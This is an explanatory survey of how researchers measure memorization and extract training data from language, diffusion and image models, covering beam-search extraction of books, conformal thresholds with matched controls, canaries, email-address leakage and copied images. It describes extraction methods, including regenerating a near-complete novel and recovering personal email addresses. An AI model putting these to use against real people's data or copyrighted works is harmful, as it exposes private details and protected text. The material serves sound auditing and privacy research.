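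With greedy decoding, near-exact matching takes almost no computation, because the tester has only one output to compare. Calculating the probability that a model will produce a near-copy is much harder, because the tester has to add up the probabilities of every text within the tolerance. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two tokens, even without counting insertions or deletions. The tester could instead sample many outputs and count the near-copies, but reliably estimating a probability of 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples for each passage.

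Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found a cheaper method. It builds on beam search, which develops several continuations at once:

1. Extend each partial continuation by its 40 likeliest next tokens.
2. Keep the 20 most probable results and repeat until the continuations are 50 tokens long.
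3. Add up the probabilities of all the finished continuations that are within the tolerance.

Everything counted in the sum is a near-copy, but the search may miss some, so the true probability is at least as high as the sum. The search takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples.

Llama 1 13B assigned a probability of 0.143 to the exact text of one passage from *The Great Gatsby*. It assigned probabilities of 0.148 and 0.067 to two near-copies, one of which was the greedy output. The three probabilities sum to 0.358, so a tester who accepts any of these versions needs 7 tries for a 95% chance of getting one, compared with 20 tries if only the exact text counts.

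On Wikipedia passages, near-exact matching raised the extraction rate of the open model OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%. In some cases the probability rose from 0 to over 0.85, meaning the model would usually produce a near-copy but never the exact text. Looser matching also counts more coincidental matches, so the matched controls need the same tolerance.

### Coverage of a whole book

An extraction rate averages over many documents, so it is a poor guide to any one book. Llama 3.1 70B reproduces only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, but has memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for individual books.

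Researchers take the first 100 tokens of a book, split them in half and calculate the probability that the model will produce the second half when given the first. They repeat this every ten characters until the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, so it gives about 27,000 overlapping passages. They overlap the passages because outsiders usually don't know how the developer divided the book for training, and because a sentence may be extractable from one starting point but not from another a few words later.

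A continuation counts as extracted if its probability is at least 0.001, or a higher cutoff if the tester prefers. Coverage is then

coverage = characters inside at least one extracted continuation / all characters in the book

Suppose a book has 10,000 characters, and the extracted continuations run from character 1 to 200, from 101 to 300 and from 901 to 1,100. Together they cover 500 different characters, so coverage is 5%. The openings don't count, because the tester supplied them.

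### Two hundred books in fourteen models

Cooper and colleagues applied this test to 200 books from Books3 and 14 open models. They picked 100 of the books at random. The rest included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta, so an average over all 200 would not describe Books3 as a whole.

Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coverage overall, and even its coverage was below 2% for most books, although it was above 10% for many. The table gives coverage for two of the books at three cutoffs.

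| Book | Model | *p* at least 1% | *p* at least 10% | *p* at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| | Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| | Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| | Llama 1 65B | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| | Pythia 12B | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

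All three models had trained on both books. At the lowest cutoff, 0.1%, coverage of *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B reached about 96%.

The most heavily memorized books were often famous ones, probably because many websites quote them. Models from different companies had often memorized the same passages, which in Toni Morrison's *Beloved* were well-known quotations that appear all over the internet. But fame does not explain the differences between models. Llama 3.1 70B had 49.1% coverage of *The Alchemist*, while the similarly sized DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B had 3.9% and 5.8%. Those two may not have been trained on the whole book. But the Llama models were all trained on Books3, and newer versions still generally memorized more than older ones of similar size. Training choices, such as how often a book is repeated, evidently matter a great deal.

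Coverage also depends on the length of the openings. For Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token openings and nearly 80% with 800-token openings. For some books, coverage levels off well below 100%, so longer openings do not make all of the text extractable.

High coverage does not mean that a user could get the whole book out of the model. The tester supplies genuine text for every passage, so anyone reconstructing a book this way would already need at least half of it. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried a different method on *Harry Potter*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and continued the text with beam search, feeding the model's output back to it 50 tokens at a time. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so their program added the next chapter heading. This produced the near-complete copy of the novel cited in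 the debate over whether a model's weights are themselves a copy. The researchers call it an extreme case, unlike most of the books they tested.

They also conclude that memorization claims are poorly suited to class actions, in which one lawsuit represents many authors, because memorization varied too much, even between books by the same author.

### Models that fill gaps

The standard test is designed for models that write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order, using the text on both sides. In training, a random share of the tokens in each passage is hidden, and the model learns to predict them. A test that supplies only the opening therefore checks just one of the many ways such a model could reproduce a passage.

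*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends probabilistic extraction to gaps anywhere in a passage. The probability of a copy depends on the order in which the model fills the gaps, which can change from run to run, so the paper averages the probability over many runs.

The number of steps also affects how likely a model is to reproduce text exactly. Suppose a two-word gap is equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles". A model that fills both blanks in one step predicts each word independently, so it writes "New York" a quarter of the time and "New Angeles" just as often. If it fills one blank first, that word determines the other, and it writes "New York" half the time. Luo and colleagues prove that dividing the same filling order into more steps never makes an exact copy less likely, provided that extra correct context never makes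 a correct prediction less likely.

Researchers fine-tuned LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion model, on the Enron emails and gave it the text leading up to each of 3,000 email addresses. When the model filled all the blanks in one step, 9 addresses had at least an even chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 tries. When it filled one token at a time, 179 did. Testers should therefore report the number of steps, since a setting chosen for speed can make a model seem to have memorized less.

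In the same test, a left-to-right model with 1.1 billion parameters reproduced 213 addresses, and a diffusion model with the same size and training reproduced 16. This suggests that diffusion models leak less, but the prompts showed only the text before each address, which suits left-to-right generation.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) varied which part of the passage the model could see. They fine-tuned two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on 10,000 texts, then showed each model 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage. The table gives the share of passages in which the model filled in the other 50 tokens exactly.

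| Tokens shown | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Last 50 | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| Middle 50 | 0.12% | 0.02% |
| First 25 and last 25 | 0.41% | 0.14% |
| 50 scattered at random | 0.37% | 0.11% |

Showing both ends of a passage more than doubled the number of copies, although the rates were small and varied between training runs. With scattered tokens, LLaDA got 56% of the individual blanks right but completed only 0.37% of passages, so accuracy on single tokens is a poor measure of copying.

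The model could have guessed some of the extra copies, because the text on both sides limits what can fit in the gap. Wang and Asokan checked this for email addresses by hiding only the address and showing LLaDA everything around it. The model filled in 1.4% of addresses correctly before fine-tuning on the Enron emails and 40.5% afterwards, so most of the recall must have come from the fine-tuning.

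That 40.5% was also higher than the figure for Llama 2 7B, a left-to-right model fine-tuned on the same emails. Greedy decoding from only the text before each address extracted 35.9% from Llama 2. But an attacker can also use the text after the address, by sampling 16 candidates and choosing the one that makes the whole passage most probable. This raised the figure to about 50%. Diffusion models still leaked less overall, but by a much smaller margin than in tests that prompt a model with only the opening of a passage.

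A model that fills gaps in any order can also reconstruct a user's prompt from the reply, a risk that left-to-right models don't have in the same form. After training on example conversations, LLaDA reconstructed 3.4% of the users' prompts word for word from the replies alone. All these results concern fine-tuning data, because the developers of LLaDA and Dream have not published the models' original training data.

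Some left-to-right models also learn to fill gaps, which is useful for writing code. During training, a program moves a stretch from the middle of a document to the end, so that the model first sees the text on both sides of it. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) compares two matched models, one trained with this method and one without, on book excerpts repeated up to 128 times. Given 100-token openings, the ordinary model assigned a probability of at least 0.001 to 3,279 continuations of 32 tokens, and the gap-filling model did so for 2,230. For the most repeated excerpts, however, the gap-filling model had more continuations that met this threshold.

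The ranking also changed with the length of the continuation, so a test at a single length could make either model look safer. When the researchers gave the gap-filling model text from both sides of a gap, the text before the gap mattered far more. Replacing it with unrelated text nearly eliminated recall, while replacing the text after the gap reduced it less. Tests that prompt with the opening of a passage are therefore still reasonable for these models, though not for diffusion models.

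### Products seen only from outside

Users of a commercial chatbot usually see only its answers, but they can send a prompt many times and count how often the model reproduces a given passage. If *n* independent tries produce no copies, the tester can be 95% confident that the probability of a copy is below about 3/*n*. For example, 300 tries without a copy put the probability below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million tries for a single prompt and passage.

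Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, typically the top 20 according to Chen and Shokri. If such a service lets the tester write the beginning of the answer, the tester can go through a passage token by token and multiply the probabilities, as with an open model. If one of the passage's tokens falls outside the top 20, the tester can only calculate an upper limit on the passage's probability.

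Outside testers can't separate the model from the product around it. A filter may block copies that the model produces, and the company may replace the model without notice. A chatbot with web search may copy a page it has just found, which doesn't show that the model memorized it, so testers should turn search off. Testers also seldom know what was in the training data. A long exact copy is still good evidence of memorization if neither the prompt nor a search supplied the text, but coverage measured from outside is only a minimum.

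Safeguards on commercial products do not prevent all extraction. Luo and colleagues report that Ahmed and colleagues, in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), obtained substantial parts of copyrighted books almost word for word.

### Copying in ordinary use

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) examined how much models copy when users make ordinary requests rather than try to extract training data. It measured the share of each answer made up of strings of at least 50 characters that appear word for word on the internet. Every model tested produced some overlap. On average, explanatory writing contained three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing. Two collections of real conversations showed rates similar to those in the experiments.

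Fifty characters is only eight or nine words, so this measure includes stock phrases that nobody would call copying. The researchers also could not search the training data, so they used text on the internet as a substitute. The overall rate is therefore not a rate of memorization. But while most answers overlapped very little, a few contained very long copied strings, which are unlikely to match by chance.

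OpenAI's expert found far less copying in the more recent search of ChatGPT conversations for the New York lawsuits than the 2024 study did, but looked only for certain publishers' articles. The 2024 study counted short matches with anything online. Even at the rate the expert found, a service that handled a billion conversations would produce about 1,200 copies from those publishers alone.

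## Setting the threshold with material the model never saw

A capable language model can complete some text it never trained on, such as stock phrases and legal notices. Some of its exact completions of training text may therefore not come from memorization. To estimate how many, a tester needs to run the same test on similar text that the model never saw.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues show the problem with a deliberately absurd test. They asked the chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, to repeat 50-token passages word for word. The model could copy each passage from the prompt, so a high score was not evidence of memorization. It exactly repeated 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages from entries that appeared after its training data ended.

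### From control scores to a threshold

Their remedy is to let matched controls decide how high a score must be before it counts as evidence of memorization. The test has five steps:

1. Fix the procedure in advance: the model, the sampling rule, the prompts, the score and the false-positive rate that the tester will accept. The score could be the generation probability of the next 50 tokens.
2. Choose matched controls, using the same rule that selected the passages under test.
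3. Score every control.
4. Sort the control scores from highest to lowest. With *N* controls and an accepted false-positive rate α, the threshold is the *K*th highest score, where *K* is α(*N* + 1) rounded down.
5. Score each passage under test in exactly the same way, and claim memorization only if its score is above the threshold. A tie does not count, and a passage that fails may still be memorized.

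Suppose a tester has 999 controls and accepts a false-positive rate of 1%. Then *K* is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the threshold is the tenth-highest control score. If that score is 0.0002, a passage with a generation probability of 0.03 is above the threshold and one with a probability of 0.0001 is below it.

The reasoning behind the 1% is simple. If the passage under test were really a non-member, nothing would set it apart from the controls, and its score would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It would therefore land in the top ten 1% of the time. Statisticians call this a conformal test. It works whatever the distribution of scores looks like, and the tester can also express the result as a p-value:

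p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

A passage passes if p is no greater than α. The smallest possible p is 1/(*N* + 1), so the lowest false-positive rate the test can support is 1% with 99 controls and 0.1% with 999.

The guarantee is an average over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. With 999 controls and a 1% target, the actual rate of false claims for any one set will usually lie between about 0.5% and 1.7%. The guarantee also applies to each passage separately, so a tester who checks 5,000 non-members at 1% should expect about 50 false claims. The simplest correction divides the accepted rate by the number of passages. Using it to keep the chance of any false claim below 5% would require about 100,000 controls.

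### Finding controls that match

Poorly chosen controls can bias the result in either direction. If the controls are harder to predict than the tested passages, the threshold will be too low and the tester will claim too much memorization. If some controls were in the training data, the threshold may be too high and the tester will miss memorization.

Testers often use text from after the model's training cutoff as controls, but the later date can make them a poor match for the training text. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) describes earlier research on benchmarks with this kind of mismatch, where a classifier that only counted words could separate members from non-members almost perfectly without consulting the model. Membership tests that did well on those benchmarks may have detected changes in topic or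 vocabulary rather than memorization. A tester can run the same check on new controls, and should look for better ones if word counts alone can distinguish them from the training text.

The choice of score seems to matter less. Al Sahili and colleagues generated 20 continuations for each of 1,000 training passages and used various membership scores to pick out the true one. Most scores did about as well as the probability the model assigned, and the best improved on it only slightly.

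### Short and long matches on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied their test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B. They drew 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the training cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and tested whether it produced the next 10 or the next 50.

| Length of continuation | Exact greedy matches, training passages | False-positive floor | Threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate | Memorized at that threshold, after subtracting the false-positive rate |
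|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 0.95 | 1.06% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 0.0000089 | 2.64% |

The false-positive floor is the rate at which the greedy test flags passages that the model never saw. For 10-token continuations, this floor is about a quarter of the 7.54% rate for training passages. Without unseen passages as controls, a researcher would have attributed the whole 7.54% to memorization. The comparison shows that a short match is weak evidence of memorization, though not which matches were guesses. A single-token match is even weaker evidence, since the model got 65% of the training passages right and 58% of the controls.

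The 50-token floor comes from one matching control. The calculation adds one match to be safe, which gives 2 in 5,001, or 0.04%. The matching control contained text from before the cutoff, so even this rate is probably too high.

Greedy decoding either produces a match or fails, so it has no threshold to adjust, but generation probabilities do have one. The model predicts many unseen 10-token continuations with great confidence, so a training passage needs a probability above 0.95 to stand out. It hardly ever gives an unseen 50-token continuation a substantial probability, so about one in 100,000 is enough. With these thresholds, the 50-token test reveals more than twice as much memorization as the 10-token test, even though it produces a tenth as many exact matches under greedy decoding.

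Controls also matter when a tester allows many tries. Under a sampling rule that considers only the 40 likeliest tokens at each step, 10.4% of the unseen 50-token continuations had some chance of appearing, so the model would eventually produce that 10.4% if given unlimited tries. Hayes and colleagues reached extraction rates of 9% and 16% on the Enron emails by allowing many tries, and those extractions can't all be counted as memorization without a similar comparison against unseen text.

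Larger models predict all text better, including text they have never seen, and the controls correct for this. In a further experiment that sampled from the full vocabulary, with a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, 2.74% of 50-token continuations counted as memorized for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, 3.68% for the 13-billion and 3.70% for the 32-billion. At a target rate of 1%, the figures were 7.62%, 9.08% and 11.38%. Memorization thus grew with size, although the two largest models could not be distinguished at the 0.1% rate.

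### Pairs of books by the same author

A false-positive rate has no clear meaning when a tester wants to know how much of one novel a model has memorized, because the tester isn't sampling from a population. Cooper and colleagues instead paired each of four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a book that the same author published after the model's training cutoff. They scored overlapping 50-token continuations throughout both books in each pair and set the threshold at the later book's highest score, rounded up to the next power of ten.

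| Book in the training data | Later book used as control | Threshold | Coverage above the threshold | Coverage at 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none | Not reported |

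A later book can quote older text, and one famous quotation could push the threshold close to 1. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and lines from *The Hunger Games*. The researchers used Claude to search the web for earlier sources of the highest-scoring passages in each control book, and they removed a passage only after a person had checked it. They left quotations in the tested books, so some of the coverage may come from text the model learned elsewhere.

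A 50-token passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹ if its tokens have an average probability of about 0.38. Excluding quotations, no passage in Dan Brown's later book scored above that.

One later book is a rougher control than 5,000 random Wikipedia passages, since an author's style can change and one plot may be more predictable than another. But a moderate mismatch would not change the conclusion, because most of the coverage remains when the threshold is 100,000 times higher. The test also evidently doesn't flag a book merely because it is older, since *Killer Instinct* was in the training data but scored almost exactly like its control, with only one passage above the threshold.

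By these thresholds, the lowest cutoff in the earlier survey of 200 books, a generation probability of 0.001, was far stricter than necessary to show memorization of ordinary prose. The survey's coverage figures are better read as estimates of how much someone could extract from the models in practice.

### Memorized but out of reach

Memorized text can be practically impossible to obtain by sampling. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95% chance of at least one copy. At a thousand tries a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Although 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* counts as memorized, only 12.3% can be reproduced word for word within 100,000 tries. The figure rises to 18.7% if each continuation can contain up to five token edits.

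Because of this gap, Cooper and colleagues call a passage extractable only if it scores above the threshold set by matched controls and the model is nearly certain to reproduce it within a realistic number of tries. Reliably repeating a passage supplied in the prompt is not evidence of memorization. More than half of *The Da Vinci Code* does show evidence of memorization, but the model can't be relied on to reproduce that text within a realistic number of tries.

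The procedure can use a search method instead of random sampling. Beam search found exact passages covering 1.8% of the novel that 100,000 random tries would probably have missed, and it used a tiny fraction of the compute. A tester who tried only random sampling would have classed those passages as impossible to extract.

The budget of 100,000 tries is an example, and the right number depends on the purpose. A publisher worried about people who want a free copy might care about ten tries, because few would keep going after that, but a privacy test would have to allow for far more. Reporting results at several budgets lets readers use the one that fits their purpose.

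### Is extraction evidence at all?

Some researchers, working without controls, mistakenly treat matches too short to distinguish recall from prediction as evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues say that *Speak, Memory* (2023) and *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which counts five-word matches, do this. Others make the opposite mistake and argue that even long completions are unreliable evidence, because models can complete text that was never in their training data.

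The best-known experiment for the second view is in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. For each model, they collected the training passages where it could produce the next 25 tokens when given the first 25, which came to about 152,000 passages for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. They then deleted every exact occurrence of these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed up to 40% of them.

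When the researchers deleted any stretch of training text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, the model could still reproduce about 1% of the passages. Many of these were patterns that a model could work out, such as counting in Roman numerals.

In a second, more adversarial experiment, the researchers took texts too recent for the models to have been trained on, including part of a newspaper article and a company's blog post. They made up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each, for example by replacing tokens at random or switching letters between upper and lower case. After fine-tuning on these versions, models could often complete the original. Even a model with half a billion parameters reproduced a text word for word when half of the tokens in every version were random. A search of the fine-tuning data for long exact matches would have found nothing, so a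 developer could truthfully say that the data contained no exact match for a text that the model could reproduce.

Cooper and colleagues reply that the deleted passages were not true non-members. If a near-duplicate remained in the data, the model had seen the content, and completing it is memorization. Liu and colleagues' evidence supports this, since they searched the data for a random sample of the surviving passages and found near-duplicates of every one. *Train Once, Answer All (2025)*, which repeats the deletion experiment on a small OLMo 2 model, suggests why near-duplicates are common. Many of the passages that model had memorized were software licences and other boilerplate, which circulate in many slightly different versions.

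So the two sides disagree less about the facts than about what "member" means. Liu and colleagues show that exact overlap is a poor definition of membership, but they also found that completion and presence in the training data usually coincided. Their experiment does little to help a defendant explain away a long, distinctive passage, unless a near-duplicate appears in an innocent source, such as a licensed excerpt or a quotation. In that case, the model has still memorized the words, but perhaps not from the plaintiff's book.

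Morris and colleagues make a different argument. Their small models eventually completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so a matched comparison wouldn't show memorization in those completions either. That result holds for particular models, data and prompts, and it doesn't weaken a claim of memorization about another model whose training passages score far above its controls.

The reply's weak point is that it depends on finding true non-members. These are hard to find because training sets are enormous and often secret, and new text constantly reuses old text. In the Wikipedia experiment, only 12 of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff. At the strictest setting, where the single highest control sets the threshold, removing those 12 raised the share of passages that counted as memorized from 0.44% to 3.06%.

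Such cleaning could also become circular. If a tester assumes that every high-scoring control was in the training data and removes it, the threshold will fall until the test finds memorization. Cooper and colleagues guard against this by removing only passages with a verified earlier source, but they look hardest at the high scores, where each removal lowers the threshold. Reporting the result before and after cleaning, as they do for Wikipedia, shows how much it depends on these decisions.

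Some works have no close match. Arthur Conan Doyle will not write another Sherlock Holmes story, so a tester would have to use other unseen mysteries or English prose in general. The result would show that the model predicts Doyle's sentences better than that prose, which is a weaker claim than a new Doyle story would support.

### Canaries and exposure

A developer who controls the training data can avoid the search for non-members by planting canaries. *The Secret Sharer* introduced the method and applied it to Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. The tester chooses a fixed format, such as "the access code is" followed by four digits, and fills in the digits at random. Some canaries go into the training data once, others tens, hundreds or thousands of times. After training, the tester ranks every possible code by the probability that the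 model gives it in that sentence, and calculates the exposure of the planted one:

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code)

There are 10,000 possible four-digit codes. If the planted code ranks first, its exposure is log₂(10,000), or about 13.3. If it ranks 100th, its exposure is about 6.6. In that case the model would almost never output the code, but training has clearly made it more likely. Schwarzschild and colleagues use exposure in their canary experiments because it can reveal slight memorization that does not show up in generated answers.

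Exposure is closely related to the conformal test. The 9,999 codes that the tester did not plant are perfectly matched controls, because they share the planted code's format and the tester picked that code at random. The planted code's rank divided by the total number of codes is the p-value, and exposure is the negative base-2 logarithm of that p-value. An exposure of 6.6 corresponds to a p-value of 1%.

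Codes the model never saw also help with interpreting low exposures. Such a code has a random rank, and its exposure averages about 1.4, so a tester should expect an exposure of 1 or 2 by chance. An exposure of 0 means that the planted code ranked last, although *Secrets Everywhere (2026)*, an audit of models that predict people's movements, explains it as no memorization. The maximum exposure also depends on the format. It is about 13.3 for four digits and 19.9 for six, so comparing exposures across formats can mislead.

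Canaries measure how readily a training process memorizes random codes. Real documents may behave differently, since a novel, unlike a canary, has meaning, style and many partial copies on the web. The method also helps little when an outsider is testing a finished model. It works best for comparing two ways of training the same model, or for checking whether a rare string can have any detectable effect on the model.

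### Prompts that give away the answer

A prompt can contain most of the answer without anyone intending it. *Rethinking LLM Memorization Through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) proposed counting a text as memorized if a computer search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B, with a slightly relaxed rule for success, and found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. But they also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training. That prompt included several of the remark's words. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but this test can't establish that, because it can also count a text the model never saw as memorized.

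The problem is especially common in tests for personal details. If a prompt names Maria Jensen and the model answers with maria.jensen at a popular email provider, it may have recalled the address or simply guessed it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much such hints matter. They tested three models with up to 13 billion parameters on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages, all from a public training set. For each prompt, they calculated an overlap score:

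overlap = length of the longest string shared by the prompt and the detail / length of the detail

The calculation ignores capitalization and punctuation. For email addresses, it scores the parts before and after the @ sign separately, then combines the two scores, weighting each by the length of its part.

Given the 100 tokens before each detail, the largest model reproduced 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). The average overlap was 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for the ones it missed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or extension that differed by only a digit or two. When the researchers counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, recall fell almost to zero.

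Discarding prompts with high overlap can remove memorized addresses along with the guesses, because a model can memorize an address that also resembles its owner's name. Comparing the results with those for unseen details is more convincing. Luo and colleagues ran the same test on 16,826 examples from outside the training data, after removing any email address that also occurred in it. At every level of overlap, the models succeeded about as often on these as on the training examples, so most of the apparent leakage for these models and prompts was guesswork.

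The finding doesn't extend to every model. The researchers did not study fine-tuning, and their models are small by current standards. In the Enron test of chat models, which discarded addresses that followed a standard pattern and used invented employees as decoys, the largest model still produced dozens of correct addresses, few of which could have been guessed from a name alone.

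## Testing images and faces

A test for copied images has to tolerate small differences, and the search can involve too many pairs of images to compare them all. Faces need a separate test, because a model can leak a person's identity without copying a photograph.

### Searching for copies of whole pictures

A typical search has four steps:

1. Choose captions from the training data, usually those of heavily duplicated pictures, which the model is most likely to have memorized.
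2. Generate many images from each caption, starting from different random noise each time.
3. Compare the images with the training set.
4. Sort the pairs by closeness and inspect the closest ones by eye.

The simplest comparison is pixel distance. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and each picture has *d* of them, then

distance = √(sum of squared differences between matching values / d)

Identical pictures have a distance of 0. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG moves it about 0.02 from the original, and the copy of Ann Graham Lotz's photograph that Stable Diffusion generated was 0.031 from its source.

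Shifting or cropping a copy can sharply raise its pixel distance from the original, even if a viewer would barely notice the change. Testers therefore also use Self-Supervised Copy Detection (SSCD), a network trained to give a picture and its altered copies similar embeddings. They commonly count an image as a copy if its cosine similarity to the original is above 0.5, though some require 0.7 for a copy of the whole picture.

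The Lotz photograph came from the best-known search of this kind, which Nasr, Hayes and colleagues ran on an early version of Stable Diffusion in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training pictures and generated 500 images from each, or 175 million in all. Comparing every image with all 160 million training pictures was impractical, so they first compared the images from each caption with one another. Different starting noise normally leads to different images, so if at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, the model had probably memorized a picture.

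Plain pixel distance caused false alarms at this stage because many unrelated images shared a grey background. The researchers instead cut each image into 16 tiles and used the distance between the two corresponding tiles that differed most. They then compared the suspected copies with the training images and confirmed 94 copies within a distance of 0.15. Inspecting the top 1,000 candidates by eye brought the total to 109. Most of these copies showed a recognizable person.

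Dividing the 109 copied pictures by the 175 million generated images would understate how often the model copied, since each picture had to appear at least ten times for the search to flag it. The search also missed rarer copies. A caption that produces a copy 1% of the time has only about a 3% chance of producing ten or more in 500 images. But the captions came from the most duplicated training pictures, so the results overstate the risk for an ordinary one.

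Google's Imagen, a larger model, copied more than Stable Diffusion. The same method found 23 memorized pictures from only 1,000 captions. The researchers also tested the pictures least like the rest of the training data. Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual, each of which occurred only once in its training set, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000.

### Small distances that mean nothing

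A fixed distance limit for detecting copies fails on simple pictures. Nasr and colleagues searched about a million images from models trained on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10. Nearly all the pairs of generated and training images closer than 0.05 were blue skies or green landscapes. One generated image was 0.06 from its nearest training picture but was not a copy, because it was about as close to many others. Another was slightly farther from its nearest training picture, at 0.07, but was a copy, because almost all the other training pictures were more than 0.2 away.

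They therefore divided the distance to the nearest training picture by half the average distance to the 50 nearest:

relative distance = distance to nearest / (0.5 × average distance to the 50 nearest)

The score is a generated image's distance from its nearest training picture, divided by half its average distance from the 50 nearest. A low score means one training picture is unusually close. An image 0.07 from its nearest picture scores 0.7 if the 50 nearest average 0.2, while an image at 0.06 scores 1.7 if they average 0.07. This method found copies of 1,280 training pictures, about 2.5% of the collection.

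Many later studies use a simpler rule, which counts an image as a copy if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. This rule fails when the training set contains duplicates. A copy of a duplicated image is about equally close to both versions, so the ratio of the two distances is near 1 and the rule misses the copy. Testers should remove duplicates from the training images they compare against.

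A model that takes no captions can also reproduce its training images. In *SIDE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated images from such models, sorted them into groups with similar embeddings and discarded the loose groups. They then trained a classifier to recognize the remaining groups and used it to steer new images towards one group at a time. This recovered training images without access to the training data, but it required the model's weights. A tester who only samples such a model at random may therefore underestimate how much it has memorized.

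They also recommend reporting two rates, the share of outputs that are copies and the number of different training images copied divided by the number of outputs. If 100 of 1,000 outputs copy the same logo, the first rate is 10% and the second is 0.1%. The first describes how often users would see a copy, and the second describes how much of the training set the search exposed.

### When copying starts, and with which pictures

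Diffusion models usually learn to make good pictures before they begin to copy. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured the gap between the two stages. They trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 celebrity photographs from the CelebA collection, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels in greyscale. At intervals during training they generated 10,000 images, computed FID against unseen faces and counted copies using the one-third rule.

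With a network of 4 million parameters, FID reached its best level after about 100,000 training steps, however many training photographs there were. Copying began after about 300 steps for each photograph in the training set, which is about 300,000 steps for a thousand photographs and 3 million for ten thousand. FID had levelled off long before then, so it did not indicate when copying began.

The delay remained when every step used the whole training set, so that all the networks had seen each photograph equally often. It therefore can't be explained just by networks seeing each photograph less often when the training set is larger. Bonnaire and colleagues propose that the delay arises because networks learn smooth functions before jagged ones. The smooth part of the denoising rule is much the same for any large sample of faces. Reproducing individual photographs requires a rule that changes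 abruptly near each one, and the network takes longer to learn such a rule when there are more photographs.

The loss on training photographs began to fall below the loss on unseen ones some time before copies appeared, so a developer could use that gap as an early warning. Wider networks reached both stages sooner. The 300-step figure will not apply to commercial models, which are far larger, work in colour and usually train with a different optimization method. In tests on artificial data, that method produced the same two stages in far fewer steps.

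A single starting time also hides large differences between pictures. In *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Merger and Goldt (2026) argue that a model copies the pictures that have few close neighbours in the training data. When many training pictures lie close together, the model can blend them into something new, but it has nothing to blend with an isolated picture.

Their theory turns on how many neighbours a picture should have:

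expected neighbours = number of training pictures × probability that a random real picture falls nearby

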